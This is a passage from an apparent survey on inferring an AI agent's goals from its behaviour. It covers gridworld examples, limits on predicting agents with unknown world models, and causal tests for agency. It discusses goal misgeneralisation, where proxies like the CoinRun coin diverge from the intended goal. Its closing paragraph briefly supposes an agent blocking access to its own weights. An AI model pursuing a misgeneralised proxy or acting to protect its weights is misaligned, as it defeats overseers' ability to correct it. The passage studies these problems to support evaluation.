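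Walls alone can still separate a particular pair of goals. Suppose the agent on the five-by-five board collects a reward for every step it spends on a square, and runs don't end at the marker. It may value only the marker's square, (5,3), at 1, or it may also value (3,1), a square on its usual route, at 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, both goals produce the training route. Under the second goal, the agent still leaves (3,1) because the higher reward at the marker justifies four more moves. The route shows only that the agent values (3,1) at less than 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

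With walls in (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,2), (3,4), (4,1) and (4,4), the only route to the marker goes up the left side and along the top. It takes ten moves, while (3,1) is still two moves away. An agent that values only the marker takes the long route. An agent that values (3,1) at 0.5 walks there and stays, because 0.5 is more than 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. This one extra board separates the two goals, although it would not separate r = 0 from r = 0.3.

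If the agent stays at (3,1), the observer, assuming a discount factor of 0.9, concludes that r lies between 0.43 and 0.73. For a less patient agent with a factor of 0.7, the same two runs imply that r lies between 0.06 and 0.34. The ranges don't overlap, so an observer who is wrong about the agent's patience will also be wrong about its goal. More boards with walls would not help, because the distance at which this agent changes its choice depends only on ln r / ln γ. The lotteries would separate the two cases, since their result doesn't depend on γ.

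Most people who later use an inferred goal want to predict what the agent will do next. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce ambiguity about the goal, aiming to generalise to new tasks as well as mimic behaviour in the old ones.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

Even a correct goal may not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer can see the agent's utility and that the agent maximises it. But the observer doesn't know the agent's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what. The agent is *grounded* if it correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the training environment.

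In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly, and blood pressure has two levels:

| Patient type | Blood pressure level | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

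The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The training data covers only types 1 and 4 at that level. Treatment 1 works for both, so it works for at least 40% of the new patients and possibly for all of them. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so its success rate is between 20% and 80%. One world model that fits the training data gives success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Another gives 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The system could have learned either model, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

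In a case like this, where the agent sees nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision d* only if some other decision d is better even in the least favourable case:

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_{d*}(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_{d*}(z).

Here z is the new fixed value and Y = 1 means success. The left side is the lowest success rate that d could have, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. The term 1 − P_{d*}(z) is the share of training cases in which z did not occur. Suppose 90% of training patients had been at level 1, and that 70% of all patients would be both at level 1 and treated successfully under treatment 1, compared with 30% under treatment 0. With the level fixed at 1, the success rate would be 70–80% for treatment 1 and 30–40% for treatment 0, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

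The condition is exact, because whenever it fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit the data, only one of which makes d* the better choice. Observing the agent in further environments, where some of the relevant variables already have their new values, narrows the range. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows how, no decision can be ruled out.

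Weaker assumptions widen the range. The table gives the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 as the system might see it, where a range that includes both signs allows either choice:

| Assumption | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The system's beliefs match the training results exactly | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Its beliefs may differ from those results by a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
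| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| It pursues a proxy with no known relation to health | −1 to 1 |

The last two rows apply to a tester who suspects goal misgeneralisation. Even a proxy that nearly always agrees with the intended goal in training adds uncertainty, and an unknown proxy leaves the tester with no information. But these ranges are worst cases over all world models, so a tester who knows something about the causal structure can narrow them.

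Some beliefs cannot be inferred from such behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell whether the agent regards its decision as fair, meaning that it would expect the same result if the person had belonged to a different group.

### Changing what the actions do

The comparisons so far start from what the agent did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents by what they would have done in other circumstances: a system is an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to choose a different policy. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

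They object to the agents-and-devices method of Orseau and colleagues because it considers only what a system actually does, and so may classify the rock as an agent. The method also has little evidence to use when the behaviour is a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal can shorten the description of such simple behaviour.

Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over many runs, and then records its choice:

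| Change | A cheese-seeking mouse | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse now slips 75% of the time | Switches to the left | It responds to where its moves lead |
| The cheese is now usually on the left | Switches to the left | It responds to where the cheese is |
| Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and then the ice changes | Doesn't respond to the ice | Its position mattered only as a means |
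| Its choice no longer affects its position, and then the cheese moves | Doesn't respond to the cheese | It had adapted because of the consequences |

The third experiment separates a final goal from a step towards it, which the MEG score can't do. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if, among other assumptions, agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. The procedure identifies the variable the agent cares about, but not which values it prefers. A mouse that avoids cheese would respond to the same changes as one that seeks it, and the experimenter would have to look at their choices to tell them apart.

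The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known it would, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. A trained policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent by this definition, while the process that trained it is. In a detailed model of actor-critic training, the procedure finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's estimates and a critic that aims to predict the reward, but it finds only one in a coarser model of the same system.

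This limits the test's usefulness for diagnosis. If applied to the CoinRun agent's training, the test would presumably identify the coin as the goal, because changing where the coins are in training changes the resulting policy. But the frozen policy runs past the coin. The test would identify the goal of the training process, which is the intended one, while the tester wants to know the policy's apparent goal.

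A tester can still use a limited version of this test on a frozen policy by changing consequences that the policy can observe. The wall at (3,1) was one such change because it altered what "right" does at (2,1). The marker planner adapted to it, but the lookup table didn't. With a language model, the tester could say that "left" and "right" have swapped. If the model doesn't adapt, it may have no goal or may not have understood the message, so the tester needs to check separately whether it can understand such messages.

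### The general case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better experiments would solve the problem, because they doubt there is a single fact to find. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse, for example, may want this piece of cheese or any cheese.

A related uncertainty is what would count as achieving the goal. If the mouse wants cheese, it isn't clear whether cream cheese or legal rights to the cheese would satisfy that goal. The agent's own representation may not settle this either. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task. They infer that an animal can behave in a goal-directed way without explicitly representing the goal.

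Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is even harder when other agents are involved, as in the example of the two mice, because a model of one agent may have to include its model of the other, which may in turn include a model of the first, and so on. People seem to stop after two or three levels, and an observer who assumes the wrong number may mistake a bluff for a preference.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to place agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how their behaviour develops, without first ascribing goals to them.

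The strongest defence accepts that goals are relative to an observer, who specifies a set of environments, a list of candidate goals and an assumption about how agents plan. Two goals count as the same if they lead to the same behaviour in all of those environments, which follows Amin and Singh's idea of equivalent rewards. For example, "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese" are the same goal unless the set includes environments where the cheese is replaced. The observer needs to be only as precise as the decision requires. Someone deciding whether to release the gridworld agent needs to know whether it follows the marker, not whether it wants the marker for its own sake.

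On this view, observers with different lists can reach different answers without either being mistaken, but those who share the same lists, assumptions and runs have to agree. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, if researchers state their assumptions and use them only where they apply.

The defence is weakest when nobody can safely or realistically test the environments that matter, such as a server on which the agent could block access to its own weights. Simulations don't avoid this difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation is relevant only to the extent that it resembles real use, and that real use keeps changing. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, a simulation is one more environment in which to observe the agent. It narrows the range of possible behaviour only as far as it varies the features that will differ in deployment.
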